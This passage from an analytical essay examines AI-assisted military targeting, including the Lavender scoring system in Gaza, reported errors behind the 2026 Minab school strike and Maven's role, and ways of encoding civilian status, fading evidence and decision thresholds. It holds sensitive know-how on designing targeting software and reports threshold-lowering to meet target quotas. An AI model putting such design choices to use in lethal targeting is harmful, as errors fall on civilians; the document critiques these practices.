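Human Rights Watch objects that the grounds for suspicion in such a system come from patterns in the data and have no basis in the law of armed conflict. Sharing a chat group or moving house is lawful, and both are common in Gaza. The organisation is also concerned about the definitions used to compile the training list. In the West Bank, Israel's military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as "terrorist groups" and detained people for membership alone. If a targeting tool's developers used similarly broad definitions, the tool would flag people who resemble human rights workers. Human Rights Watch raises this as a risk and does not report that it happened.

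A face identifies a person more reliably than a phone, which others may borrow, as the officers' stories showed. Face recognition software converts an image into a mathematical description and compares it with descriptions in a database. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, distinguishes verification, which compares a face with one claimed identity, from identification, which compares it with every face in the database. Both return a probability that two images show the same person, and an operator has to decide how high that probability must be to count as a match.

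Identification produces more false matches because it makes more comparisons. If a hypothetical checkpoint camera compares each passer-by with a watchlist of 1,000 people, and one comparison in 100,000 gives a false match, about one innocent passer-by in 100 will trigger a false alarm, or roughly 200 if 20,000 people pass. Poor light, movement and awkward angles make false matches more likely, and Andersin notes that these conditions are common in Gaza. She cites whistleblowers who said biometric systems there had flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants, which led to wrongful arrests.

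Even a perfect face match only identifies a man and cannot show whether he has a combat function, is fighting now or has surrendered. A wounded fighter still has the same face, but attacking him may now be unlawful. If the database records someone's role incorrectly, the person matched to that record will be misclassified too.

Face recognition may still help to confirm that the person found is the person sought. If the target's brother is carrying the target's phone, a clear image of the brother could stop the attack. Andersin concludes in her article that the technology can make identification more accurate and support compliance with the law, depending on the environment. In a later post for the Lieber Institute, she is much more critical of how Israel has used such systems. It is uncertain whether Lavender uses face recognition data. Andersin infers that it may from a 2023 remark by an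 Israeli intelligence commander, and Rosenzweig and Pacholska write in *The Use of Facial Recognition for Targeting under International Law* that little is known about the use of face recognition for targeting in general.

### The argument that violations are built in

Rehak and Woodcock made the broadest legal case against this kind of scoring in "Automating civilian harm", a paper for the June 2026 FAccT conference. They judge Lavender together with the tools and procedures around it, and argue that its use leads to systematic violations of international humanitarian law. According to *Zwanzig Sekunden pro Ziel* (2026), a blog post summarising their interview, Woodcock concludes that the system violates all three main principles (distinction, precautions and proportionality) because of how it is built, not because of individual errors.

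Rehak set out the reasoning in a talk in May, recorded in the Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz's *Bericht* (2026). On the principle of distinction, he argues that the category "Hamas" in practice includes administrative staff and people whose contacts and movements merely resemble a militant's. In his view, an army that can lower the threshold whenever it runs short of targets is filling a quota instead of identifying dangers. Misclassification is a normal product of pattern matching, so he thinks nobody can excuse the resulting deaths as isolated mistakes or call the attacks "targeted killings".

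Rehak's argument about precautions and proportionality concerns how the army acted on the score. The army permitted fewer civilian deaths in strikes on junior targets than in strikes on senior ones, yet it used cheaper, less precise bombs against the junior targets. Rehak sees a contradiction, because keeping to the lower limit would require the more precise weapons for those strikes.

The argument about distinction is strong if the reports of the practice are accurate. A high score and a check that the target is male do not verify the particular person's status, however good the software is. Attacking the rescue worker on this basis would still be unlawful even if 99 of the other 100 people with his score were fighters, provided that the army could feasibly have found out where he worked.

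The argument from error rates is weaker. Every way of identifying fighters produces some errors, including informants and soldiers' eyesight, and the law does not condemn an attacker for a reasonable mistake. A method that was wrong about one person in ten might satisfy several standards of certainty that states and scholars have proposed, if it measured the right thing and the attacker had no feasible way to check further. But knowing the error rate in advance matters, because a commander who knows that a tenth of the names on a list are wrong cannot reasonably treat each name as settled.

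Rehak goes further in *AI as moral red herring in warfare* (2026), the summary of another talk, and says the actual goal of such systems is to harm civilians. Evidence about how a score works cannot establish that, because a badly trained classifier and a deliberately indiscriminate one could mark the same people. A claim about purpose needs evidence of what commanders knew and wanted. The case as a whole also relies heavily on the testimony that Israel's military disputes.

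### Scores as leads

Defenders of such software usually argue that analysts use a score only to decide whom to investigate. The law of armed conflict restricts attacks but has few rules about whom an army may suspect. Armies have always investigated people because of rumours much less reliable than a statistical model. On this view, a score may lawfully serve as a lead if independent evidence then establishes the person's status. Israel's military describes its use of Lavender in similar terms.

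Human Rights Watch would reject even this, because it considers positive-unlabeled learning inadequate for informing decisions about lawful targets. It compares the method to predictive policing, in which surveillance of the whole population reverses the presumption of innocence. The comparison seems right for a system whose output people act on directly. It is weaker when the output is used only as a lead, because an army can investigate a man while still treating him as a civilian. Mass surveillance may still violate his right to privacy.

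*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf 2025) divides the use of these systems into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. This division is useful for working out which checks a lead needs. The rescue worker's case involves a mistake of each kind, and further surveillance of his old phone would not correct any of them. Counting civil defence staff as operatives is a mistake of legal qualification, which a lawyer could catch before any software runs. Mistaking his night shifts for militant activity is a mistake of classification, and following his old phone to his cousin's house is a mistake of location.

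The evidence that follows a lead also has to be independent of the score. Suppose, using invented figures, that a correctly calibrated score gives a man a 20 per cent chance of being a fighter, or odds of one to four. An informant who knows nothing of the phone data then places him in a rocket crew, and such reports are 16 times as common about fighters as about civilians. The odds become 16 to four, and the chance rises to 80 per cent, which would not settle the legal question by itself. If the new item is instead that he shares a WhatsApp group with a commander, and the score already reflects this, the chance stays at 20 per cent, though a hurried reader may well find the thicker file more convincing. An analyst therefore has to know what went into the score before deciding what confirms it.

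The netzpolitik.org interview gives a figure of around 1,000 potential targets a day. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review them all in under six hours. If each review took two hours, an illustrative figure that allows little time to find out what a man does for a living, the same list would require 250 analysts working eight-hour days. An army without that many analysts has to investigate fewer names or stop treating the scores as leads that need investigation. Human Rights Watch argues in its 2026 submission on military AI that a party that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems used for state coercion, criticizes Lavender because its degree of automation lets operators defer to it, which leaves little room for anyone to contest the result.

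An analyst who investigates the rescue worker may find that his shift rota explains the night calls and drop him as a target. But basic positive-unlabeled learning has no category for people whom analysts have cleared, so he goes back among the unlabeled. Because his job and phone habits are the same, the software will flag him again the next time it runs unless somebody records the finding separately.

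## Representing a status that changes over time

When an analyst clears the rescue worker, the record of that finding has to stay accurate if his status changes. A fixed label of "civilian" becomes wrong if he joins the armed wing, as does "member" when a fighter leaves it. Designers can store a fixed label, store dated events and work out the label from them, or store a probability that changes as the evidence ages.

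| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent flag | One decision, entered once | The same label on every later date | The facts change and nobody removes the flag |
| Time-stamped rules | Dated events (joining, setting off, returning, surrendering) and rules for their legal effect | "Protected", "open to attack" or "check again" at a given moment | Analysts miss the event that ends a status, or the rules adopt a disputed reading of the law |
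| Ageing probability | A first estimate, its date, and the rates at which people start and stop | A percentage for a given moment | The rates are guesses, and a percentage is not a legal category |

### The permanent flag and the school at Minab

A permanent flag takes little storage and is easy to read, and it does little harm for some targets, such as runways, which usually remain runways from one year to the next. People change roles more often. In the 30-day case, a flag left a man open to attack for ten days after he had started work in a bakery. Buildings can also change use, as an American strike in Iran showed.

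On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab during morning lessons. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, while a United Nations mission counted 157 dead. According to Air Force Times, the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The building was once inside the base, but Amnesty International found from satellite images that it was walled off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016.

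The change was visible in commercial satellite images from 2018, which showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports. The Decoder reports that an American analyst recorded the new use in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. The database still listed the building as part of the base. A legal analysis at Just Security says that officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly produced coordinates from that entry without checking whether it was current.

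Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that each American target record has a "basic encyclopedia" number and that intelligence agencies are supposed to maintain the information filed under it. It also cites a Washington Post report that the military added hundreds of locations to its potential target lists in the weeks before the war, which left reviewers with far more to check.

Three sources told CNN that the platform for developing targets also contained alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen writes in a later CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets.

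If those accounts are right, the system tracked the entry's age, so the entry was not quite a permanent flag. But its age did not affect the building's status, and the building stayed available as a target whether or not anyone read the alert. Under a stricter design, the entry would have expired and the building would have left the target list until someone looked at a recent image. Commanders could presumably have overridden that too, but someone would then have had to approve this particular building on old evidence, instead of disregarding a general warning.

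Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The argument is strong for a planned strike on a fixed building, since evidence of the building's new use had been available for years. The number of targets makes checking harder, but the attacker chose that number. The UN mission went further and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, which also depends on what the commanders knew. The reported decision to bypass the warnings is relevant to what they knew, but they could have received a general warning about old data without knowing that this particular building was a school.

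### What the reports attribute to AI

American forces were using the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the software company Palantir that combines surveillance and intelligence data and helps staff manage targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Former officials told him that such systems had largely done what they were programmed to do, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

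Accounts of Maven's part in this strike differ. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. Accounts also differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model used with Maven. The Decoder relays reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest.

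In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who said that flawed intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI contributed to the US strike on an Iranian school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a newsletter hostile to the administration, summarises the findings. That article and IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) both describe AI as one of several causes, but their headlines name only AI as a cause.

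The officials used "overreliance" to mean that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence about a target. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence. If both statements are true, the staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not consider its job. The wrong label also predated the war. If Maven did recommend the site, it used an entry that people had left uncorrected for years, and even a flawless ranking program might have recommended the site.

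All of this depends on anonymous officials, because the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November. It had assigned the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a first version in April, according to members of Congress. On 19 May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) quoted the head of Central Command saying the Pentagon was "coming to an end" of its investigation. In July, Cohen's sources said that leaders had not ordered the usual in-depth review of all the imagery and intelligence. A US official responded that the independent inquiry had replaced that review and was taking a long time because the failures went back years.

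President Trump said that month that an error or old intelligence was "possible", but that he did not think there could be a conclusive report. In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), from the small partisan site Crust News, relayed a Bloomberg report that the defence secretary's advisers had ruled out publication before the 3 November elections. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Software that compares old labels with new images might well have detected a football pitch. Whether it would have prevented the strike depends on whether a mismatch suspends the target or only adds another alert.

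### Dated events and a civilian default

A rule-based system can start from the presumption that a person is a civilian and store what he does, with dates, instead of storing a label. For a war against an armed group, a simplified set of rules on Melzer's reading of the law could look like this:

1. A person is protected from attack unless rule 2 or rule 3 applies.
2. A person is open to attack from the start of a specific hostile act, including preparation and the journey out, until the end of the return journey.
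3. A person is open to attack from the day he takes up a continuous combat function until the day he gives it up.
4. A person who is out of combat, for example because he has surrendered, is protected even if rule 2 or rule 3 applies.

Suppose a shopkeeper acting as a lookout for an ambush sets off with a radio at 06:10, and by 09:40 has hidden it and is serving customers. If an officer asks about 08:00, rule 2 overrides the default and the answer is "open to attack". If he asks about 10:00, no exception applies, so the answer is "protected", and nobody has to remember to remove a flag. If a stray bullet had left her helpless at 07:45, rule 4 would protect her from then on. If it turns out that an informant named the wrong woman, an analyst can delete the 06:10 event, which restores her protection for the whole morning.

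The system is weakest at recording the event that ends a status, because an army is more likely to notice an ambush than a lookout going home. If nobody records her return, rule 2 will keep her open to attack indefinitely, just as a permanent flag would, even though her status has a date attached.

A fifth rule should therefore limit how long an event can support an attack without fresh confirmation. After that period, the output changes to "check again". The period might be a few hours for an ambush and weeks or months for a combat function. If it is too short, the army will sometimes lose a lawful target who is still fighting, although a new sighting can reopen the case. The presumption of civilian status favours a shorter period because the army may attack a civilian, such as a shopkeeper at work, if the period is too long.

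An expiry date for membership can mark when the attacker's information becomes too old to satisfy the verification duty, which also applies to members. It need not imply that the member has left, so an American designer could use one even though the United States treats a member as a lawful target until he clearly disengages.

Each event also needs two timestamps, one for when it happened and one for when the system received it. Suppose a strike kills the lookout at 08:10, and the report that she was helpless arrives at 08:30. She was already protected, but the attacker may have had no way of knowing. If the report had arrived at 08:00 and nobody had opened it, the case against the attacker would be much stronger. The two cases look the same in a database that stores only the time of the injury. Two timestamps would not have been enough in the Minab case, because the 2019 note never reached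 the database that the target developers used.

Rules also let a reviewer find the line of code behind a legal choice, which is seldom possible with a trained classifier. To follow Boothby instead of Melzer, a designer would add a rule that keeps a person who participates repeatedly open to attack between acts. In the 30-day case, running the same events with this rule increases the time the person is open to attack from 12 hours to 432.

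### The framework of Kwik, Zurek and van Engers

Kwik and colleagues designed a hypothetical targeting system in 2022 with legal tests built in from the start. It has two parts. The first can use neural networks. It generates the available decisions (each a combination of target, weapon and method), predicts their results with probabilities, and estimates how far each result would promote values such as military advantage or civilian life. The second part applies explicit rules to those estimates, so that people can see why a decision passed or failed. The proportionality rule, for example, is:

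expected harm to civilians / expected military advantage ≤ *p*

where *p* is the highest ratio that the system accepts. Other filters enforce weapons treaties, reduce civilian harm, and choose the less harmful of two targets that offer a similar advantage. The system then ranks the decisions that pass every filter by military advantage.

Kwik and colleagues give the rule of distinction no such formula and no filter of its own, leaving it to target development. They deal with time by repeating the tests until the moment of attack and cancelling the attack if an assumption about the target no longer holds. This would cancel an attack if the system had observed the target surrendering. But they do not model when a civilian's participation begins or ends, and they have no rule for a person whose status remains in doubt.

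This gap affects the later tests. If the system wrongly labels a man a fighter, those tests will count his death as military advantage, and the filters for civilian harm will consider only the people around him. A correct proportionality formula cannot repair that mistake. They hold that legal tests should be explicit and explainable, and by that principle distinction ought to have a module in the second part, something like the dated rules above. They accept that telling combatants from civilians may still be very hard to implement, and expect earlier success with tasks such as telling military aircraft from civilian ones.

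A second model from 2022, by Zurek and colleagues, also concerns proportionality. It breaks military advantage into components such as ground gained and disruption of the enemy, and gives each value a numerical weight. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose tying every AI agent to a legally responsible person and checking coded clauses each time the agent acts, under the law in force at that moment. Their proposal covers AI agents in general, including autonomous weapons, and addresses changes in the law more than changes in a target's status. The rules changed in July 2023, for example, when the Defense Department revised the American manual. Software written to follow the earlier text would then have had the wrong starting point for people whose status was unknown.

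### Whether coding makes the law more definite

Many lawyers doubt that anyone can write these rules as code. Kwik and colleagues report their objection that decisions under humanitarian law, most clearly those about distinction and proportionality, involve many subjective variables that only people can practically evaluate. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that the targeting rules could not be quantified. For the lookout, the difficult part is deciding whether walking up a hill with a radio was a hostile act, since a shepherd may do the same. A rule can state what follows from "she set off to take part in an ambush", but someone still has to decide whether she did.

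Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, argues that because software needs exact parameters, states that use it will have to specify what they mean by open-ended terms, and the law itself will become more definite. He expects states to define direct participation in hostilities through scenarios prepared in advance, and to express doubt as a percentage. Set levels of statistical certainty would then replace the reasonable commander standard. He thinks these definitions might apply only to machines, but finds it more plausible that commanders would come to use them for all their decisions. Allies that share procedures could turn the definitions into common standards.

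Vestner is probably right that coding forces choices. A programmer has to enter the number of hours for which an unconfirmed hostile act can support an attack, and a staff lawyer asked to approve that number cannot answer that it depends on the circumstances. These choices may not become law, however, because a secret setting in one army's software is poor evidence of customary law. Vestner also notes that states may avoid agreeing on numbers so that they keep their freedom of action.

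A precisely written rule can still be wrong. Melzer's three tests for direct participation are harm, a causal link and a connection to one side of the conflict. Vestner thinks that outsiders can observe the first two, but that the third is hard to identify because it is closely related to intent. He expects software to infer it from behaviour, and compares this to "signature strikes", in which forces attack unidentified people whose activities fit a profile. Melzer's test depends more on the purpose of the operation than on intent, but a camera cannot see that purpose either. A profile such as "armed men moving at night towards a road" would also fit villagers who are defending their homes from looters and remain protected from attack. Writing the profile down means the same mistake is made each time it is applied, but also lets a reviewer find the mistake.

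### A probability that fades as evidence ages

Rules treat an event as having happened or not. The third design keeps the uncertainty and lets it grow with time. Its simplest version assumes that a person is always in one of two states, participating or not participating, and moves between them at constant rates. Write *P* for the probability that he is participating, *a* for the daily rate at which people who are not participating start, and *b* for the daily rate at which participants stop. Then:

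rate of change of *P* = *a*(1 − *P*) − *bP*

The first term is the flow into participation and the second the flow out. They balance when *P* equals *q* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), the long-run share of time that such a person spends participating. If the probability was *P*₀ at the last sighting, then *t* days later it is:

*P*(*t*) = *q* + (*P*₀ − *q*)e^(−(*a* + *b*)*t*)

As the exponential term shrinks towards zero, the old sighting matters less and the estimate approaches *q*. Suppose, using invented values, that an observer was 95 per cent sure the person was participating, so *P*₀ is 0.95, and that *a* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.5. Participation then lasts two days on average, with an average of 50 days between episodes, and *q* is about 0.04.

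Membership of an armed group usually lasts longer. If members leave at a rate of 0.002 a day and never rejoin, *q* is zero and the formula reduces to 0.95 × e^(−0.002*t*). The table compares the two.

| Days since the last good evidence | Probability that he is participating | Probability that he is a member |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 58% | 95% |
| 3 | 23% | 94% |
| 30 | 4% | 89% |
| 365 | 4% | 46% |

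Evidence of participation falls to even odds after about 31 hours, and evidence of membership after about 321 days, so a single expiry date for a person's whole file would be a mistake. The person's location may be out of date within minutes and their phone number within a week, while their face will stay much the same for years.

The value of *b* depends on which side of the legal dispute about time is adopted. If participation means one six-hour delivery, the average stay in that state is a quarter of a day and *b* is 4. The 95 per cent then falls to about 2 per cent after one day. On Boothby's reading, a persistent fighter may continue participating for weeks between attacks, so *b* is much smaller and the same sighting supports an attack for much longer. An engineer who estimates *b* from data has to know which reading the people who labelled the data used.

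The model can also raise a probability without new information. In a village with heavy fighting, for example, *a* might be 0.3 and *b* 0.2, which makes *q* 0.6. A patrol talks to a man there and concludes that there is only a 5 per cent chance he is taking part. Four days later, with nothing new known about him, the formula gives 53 per cent. This may be a reasonable forecast for people in that village, but using it as a basis for attack reverses the presumption of civilian status, because the man has moved towards being a target merely by living there. A designer can prevent this with a rule that the passage of time may weaken the evidence against a person but never strengthen it.

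### Why the rates are hard to estimate

To measure *a* and *b* directly, analysts would have to watch a representative group of people and record each time anyone started or stopped participating. But armies mostly watch people they already suspect, and they see attacks more easily than they see people going home. Two sightings a month apart could also come from either one long period of participation or two short ones.

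Leaving an armed group is even harder to observe, because a deserter may hide from both sides. If an army counts everyone on its membership list whom it kills as a member at death, it will never record that some had already left, and it will underestimate how often members leave. It will then keep old entries on the list for longer, exposing more former members to attack. Checks after strikes could correct this, but the Lavender sources said that the army stopped checking whether strikes on junior operatives had killed the target.

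Small errors in the rate have large effects over a year. With the same invented membership figures, halving the leaving rate to 0.001 raises the probability after a year from 46 to 66 per cent, and doubling it to 0.004 lowers it to 22 per cent. Rates also change suddenly. After a ceasefire or the collapse of a unit, thousands of people may stop fighting in the same week, which would make a rate estimated the previous month useless.

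People also leave at different rates. Suppose that half of a group are conscripts who leave at a rate of 0.004 a day and the other half are committed fighters who never leave. The average rate at the start is still 0.002, but after a year the probability for a randomly chosen person from the original list is 59 per cent instead of 46. That average doesn't describe anyone on the list well, because the figure is 22 per cent for a conscript and 95 per cent for a committed fighter.

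### What silence shows

Analysts often have no new information about a person at all, and what this implies depends on how closely they were watching. Take the man whose probability of participating has fallen to 23 per cent after three days. The invented cases below each add one day on which the sensors report nothing suspicious:

- Phone monitoring would notice 30 per cent of participants and never raises a false alarm. The silence lowers the probability from 23 to 17 per cent.
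- A drone has watched him all day and would notice 95 per cent of participants. The probability falls to about 1.5 per cent.
- Fighters have learned to switch off their phones, so 90 per cent of participants are silent on a given day but only 60 per cent of other people. The probability rises to 31 per cent.

The third case shows why it is dangerous to treat silence as grounds for attack. A quiet phone may belong to a careful fighter, but also to someone who has fled, died, run out of credit or given the phone to his brother. Silence is even more ambiguous as evidence about membership, since a member on leave and a former member can behave identically for months. A system should at least record whether there was surveillance that day, because an empty field could mean either that no activity was seen or that nobody was looking.

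Designers can combine the two approaches by using dated rules to determine whether the known facts would permit an attack, and the fading probability to determine when someone has to look again. The lookout's file would then come up for review within hours of her last sighting, and a commander's within weeks. A rise in a probability without new observations would not make either person a target.

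## Representing doubt in a score, a threshold and a default

Even with dated rules and fading probabilities, the evidence about most people will be mixed, so a designer has to decide what the system shows about them. How much doubt remains depends first on how rare fighters are. In an invented territory with 1,000,000 adults, 25,000 are fighters. The software marks 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly marks 3 per cent of the civilians.

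| | Fighters | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 22,500 | 29,250 | 51,750 |
| Not marked | 2,500 | 945,750 | 948,250 |
| Total | 25,000 | 975,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 51,750 people on the list, 22,500 are fighters, a precision of 43 per cent. The rest are civilians, even though the software correctly classifies 97 per cent of civilians and 90 per cent of fighters.

Odds can be used to calculate how much more evidence is needed. Before the software runs, the odds that a person is a fighter are one to 39. A mark is 30 times as common among fighters as among civilians (90 per cent against 3), so the odds for a marked person are 30 to 39, a probability of 43 per cent, as before. To reach 95 per cent, or odds of 19 to one, a mark would have to be 741 times as common among fighters. Software that still found 90 per cent of fighters could then wrongly mark no more than about 1,200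 of the 975,000 civilians. Alternatively, the army could treat the mark as a lead and reach 95 per cent by finding independent evidence that is about 25 times as common among fighters as among civilians.

### Four ways to encode the presumption

A designer can build the presumption of civilian status into the starting probability, the threshold, the default output or a separate output for unsettled cases. The table applies each option to two invented men whom the software marked because of their phone records. One lives in an ordinary part of the territory and the other in a district where half the adults are fighters. After the mark, the second man's odds of being a fighter are 30 to one, a probability of 97 per cent.

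| Encoding | Man in an ordinary area | Man in the district |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability equal to the local base rate | 43% | 97% |
| Threshold of 95% | Not marked as a target | Marked as a target |
| "Protected" unless two independent, recent reports describe a combat role | Protected | Protected |
| Abstention between 20% and 99% | Not settled | Not settled |

A low starting probability is statistically sound, because a system that ignores the base rate will greatly overestimate almost everyone's probability of being a combatant. But such a starting point is a poor substitute for a legal presumption. The man in the district loses most of the benefit of the low start because of his address. A designer could start him at 2.5 per cent like everyone else, but the estimates for his district would then be wrong. Any kind of evidence can also raise the probability, including a rescue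 worker's night shifts.

A high threshold raises the score required for the system to act, without changing the estimate itself. This works only if the score is a calibrated probability and not just a measure of resemblance.

The default output comes closest to the legal rule, because it restricts the kind of evidence that can remove protection as well as the amount. Phone patterns are not on the list of acceptable evidence, so both men stay protected. As a result, the army will also spare some real fighters about whom it has only phone data. The designer can undermine the default by putting weak evidence on the list, such as a high rating combined with a male voice.

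Abstention adds an output, "not settled", for cases that the evidence does not resolve. Because the law protects the person in the meantime, "not settled" bars an attack just as "protected" does, but it also sends an analyst to look further. An officer who is short of targets may misread it as "probably a lawful target". A careful design would combine these methods, keeping the civilian default and using the threshold as an additional minimum.

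### Deriving a threshold from the costs of error

The law does not supply a number for the threshold, but decision theory does if somebody first states how bad each mistake is.

Suppose that attacking a civilian counts as 19 times as bad as sparing a fighter, and write *p* for the probability that the person is a fighter. Attacking him has an expected cost of 19 × (1 − *p*), and sparing him has an expected cost of *p*. Attacking is the less costly choice when:

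19 × (1 − *p*) < *p*

19 < 20*p*

*p* > 0.95

If attacking a civilian is *k* times as bad as failing to attack a fighter, the threshold is *k*/(*k* + 1). Schmitt and Schauss proposed this comparison for attacks under uncertainty, with the fighter's value set at 1 and the civilian's at 19.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the judgment that a threshold implies. Vestner thinks that armed forces can easily express doubt as a probability, and gives 80 per cent as an example of a threshold. This implies that killing a civilian is four times as bad as sparing a fighter. He would let thresholds vary with the situation, the target and the possible harm to others, but never fall below 50 per cent, because the uncertainty would then exceed the certainty. A threshold of 50 per cent implies that killing a civilian is no worse than sparing a fighter. Schmitt and Schauss note that American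 policy in 2013 required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active fighting. A designer who read that as 99 per cent would be treating the killing of a civilian as 99 times as bad as sparing a fighter.

The commander can often look again before choosing between attacking and dropping the case. Suppose another look would settle the question but carries a loss of 0.2 on the same scale, because the fighter may get away. Attacking at once is then better than looking only if 19 × (1 − *p*) is less than 0.2, that is, if *p* is above about 99 per cent. Dropping the case is better than looking only if *p* is below 20 per cent. The table above uses these limits for abstention. A check with so small a loss therefore raises the threshold for an immediate attack from 95 to 99 per cent, which fits the attacker's duty to do whatever checking is feasible. For a soldier under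 fire who cannot look again, the threshold remains 95 per cent.

### Whether the law trades one error for another

The calculation weighs killing a civilian against sparing a fighter. Article 50(1) does not provide for such weighing, and the weighing in the proportionality rule applies only to harm to bystanders.

A threshold set by weighing the harm of attacking a civilian against the harm of sparing a fighter also builds in an allowance for killing civilians. If an army attacks 1,000 people who each have a 95 per cent chance of being fighters, it should expect 50 of them to be civilians, yet all 1,000 attacks meet any threshold of 95 per cent or lower. The law may excuse a reasonable mistake about any one of the 50, but it does not permit a commander to accept 50 mistakes in advance.

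A defender of the formula can answer that every army attacks without complete certainty, so its practice implies some ratio even if nobody writes it down. This is a good reason to use the formula to criticise that practice. Attacking everyone on the 43 per cent list would make sense only if killing a civilian were about 0.77 times as bad as sparing a fighter. A commander who would not endorse that comparison should not attack from the list. Even if the commander would endorse it, a strike may still be unlawful, because the attacker may have ignored a feasible check or relied on the wrong kind of evidence.

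Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, objects to relying on numbers more generally. In *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), she warns that armed forces are translating complex ethical and legal judgments into numeric thresholds and statistical models. One of her examples is the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher-level approval. She regards AI as the next step in an older trend, which her article *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* traces to the Vietnam War. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, extend the criticism to systems that help select and validate targets. They argue that numerical thresholds can narrow human judgment and steer commanders towards the machine's choice.

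Dorsey's two solo works are mainly about proportionality. No amount of surveillance could reveal how many civilian deaths are "excessive", because there is no hidden fact for a number to estimate. Whether a man belongs to a rocket crew, however, is a fact, and a probability about it can be well or badly founded. Her criticism is therefore weaker against estimating membership than against turning the estimate into a verdict. An officer who sees a score of 96 beside a threshold of 95 may well stop asking what the score is based on. How often this happens is less clear, because Shoker and Dorsey point largely to the pace of the campaigns in Gaza and Iran, which makes it hard to separate the effect of numbers from the effect of haste.

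Removing the numbers would also have a drawback, since a commander who never saw the 43 per cent figure could keep believing the list was mostly right.

### When the threshold follows the demand for targets

According to B., one of Abraham's sources, the army lowered Lavender's threshold on days when it ran short of targets. A threshold lowered for this reason no longer represents doubt, because a shortage of targets doesn't change the evidence about anyone or the harm of a mistaken attack.

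A commander might reply that an offensive is about to begin, so every fighter he spares is now more dangerous. This argument at least concerns the harm an error would do, although the legal objection to trading one kind of error for another still applies. If the danger is his real reason for lowering the threshold, he should be willing to lower it even on a day when the target list is full.

Lowering the threshold also adds people who are less likely to be fighters than the average for the whole list suggests. In an invented example, a threshold of 90 produces 1,000 names, of which 900 belong to fighters. Lowering it to 80 adds another 1,000 names, of which 600 belong to fighters. The precision of the whole list falls from 90 to 75 per cent, but among the newly added targets it is 60 per cent. If staff checked a sample before the change, their result does not cover the new names.

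A daily quota has the same effect as lowering the threshold. If the software supplies the 100 highest-scoring people not yet attacked each day, the evidence for including the hundredth will tend to get weaker as the campaign goes on.

Demand and staffing can legitimately influence whom analysts investigate. A unit with twice as many analysts can look into weaker leads, as long as the standard for attacking anyone does not change.

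### What a "10 per cent error" can mean

Abraham reports that officers knew Lavender made what they regarded as errors in about 10 per cent of cases. Andersin describes the same report as giving the system "90 percent accuracy". Neither phrase establishes what the 10 per cent is a share of, and the possible answers differ greatly. The table uses the reported peak of 37,000 names and the invented territory.

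| Ten per cent of | Result |
|---|---|
| The 37,000 people on the list | 3,700 people wrongly on the list |
| The 975,000 civilians | 97,500 civilians wrongly marked, more than the whole list |
| The 25,000 fighters | 2,500 fighters missed, and no information about civilians |
| All 1,000,000 adults | 100,000 people wrongly sorted, in an unknown mixture |

The officers' account supports the first reading, because staff reportedly drew their sample of several hundred from the list itself. If they checked 300 people, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 14 per cent because of sampling error alone, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 errors on a list of 37,000. This range assumes that the sample was random, the list had not changed since, and the checkers made no mistakes.

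The size of the armed group provides another check. The invented territory has only 25,000 fighters, so at least 12,000 names on any list of 37,000 must be wrong, whatever a sample shows. If an army says 90 per cent of 37,000 names are correct, it implies that the group has at least 33,300 members. Analysts can compare that number with independent estimates of the group's strength. If it is too high, either the error rate is wrong or the checkers counted people outside the armed wing. The second explanation is plausible for Lavender, since the reported check was for affiliation with Hamas.

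### How separate doubts combine

A correct name on the list does not settle who will die in the strike. The man may be a fighter while the person carrying his phone is someone else, or the phone may no longer be in the house. Suppose that the army is 90 per cent sure of his status, 90 per cent sure that the person it is tracking is him, and 90 per cent sure of the address. If mistakes at the three steps are independent, the chance that all three are right is:

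0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

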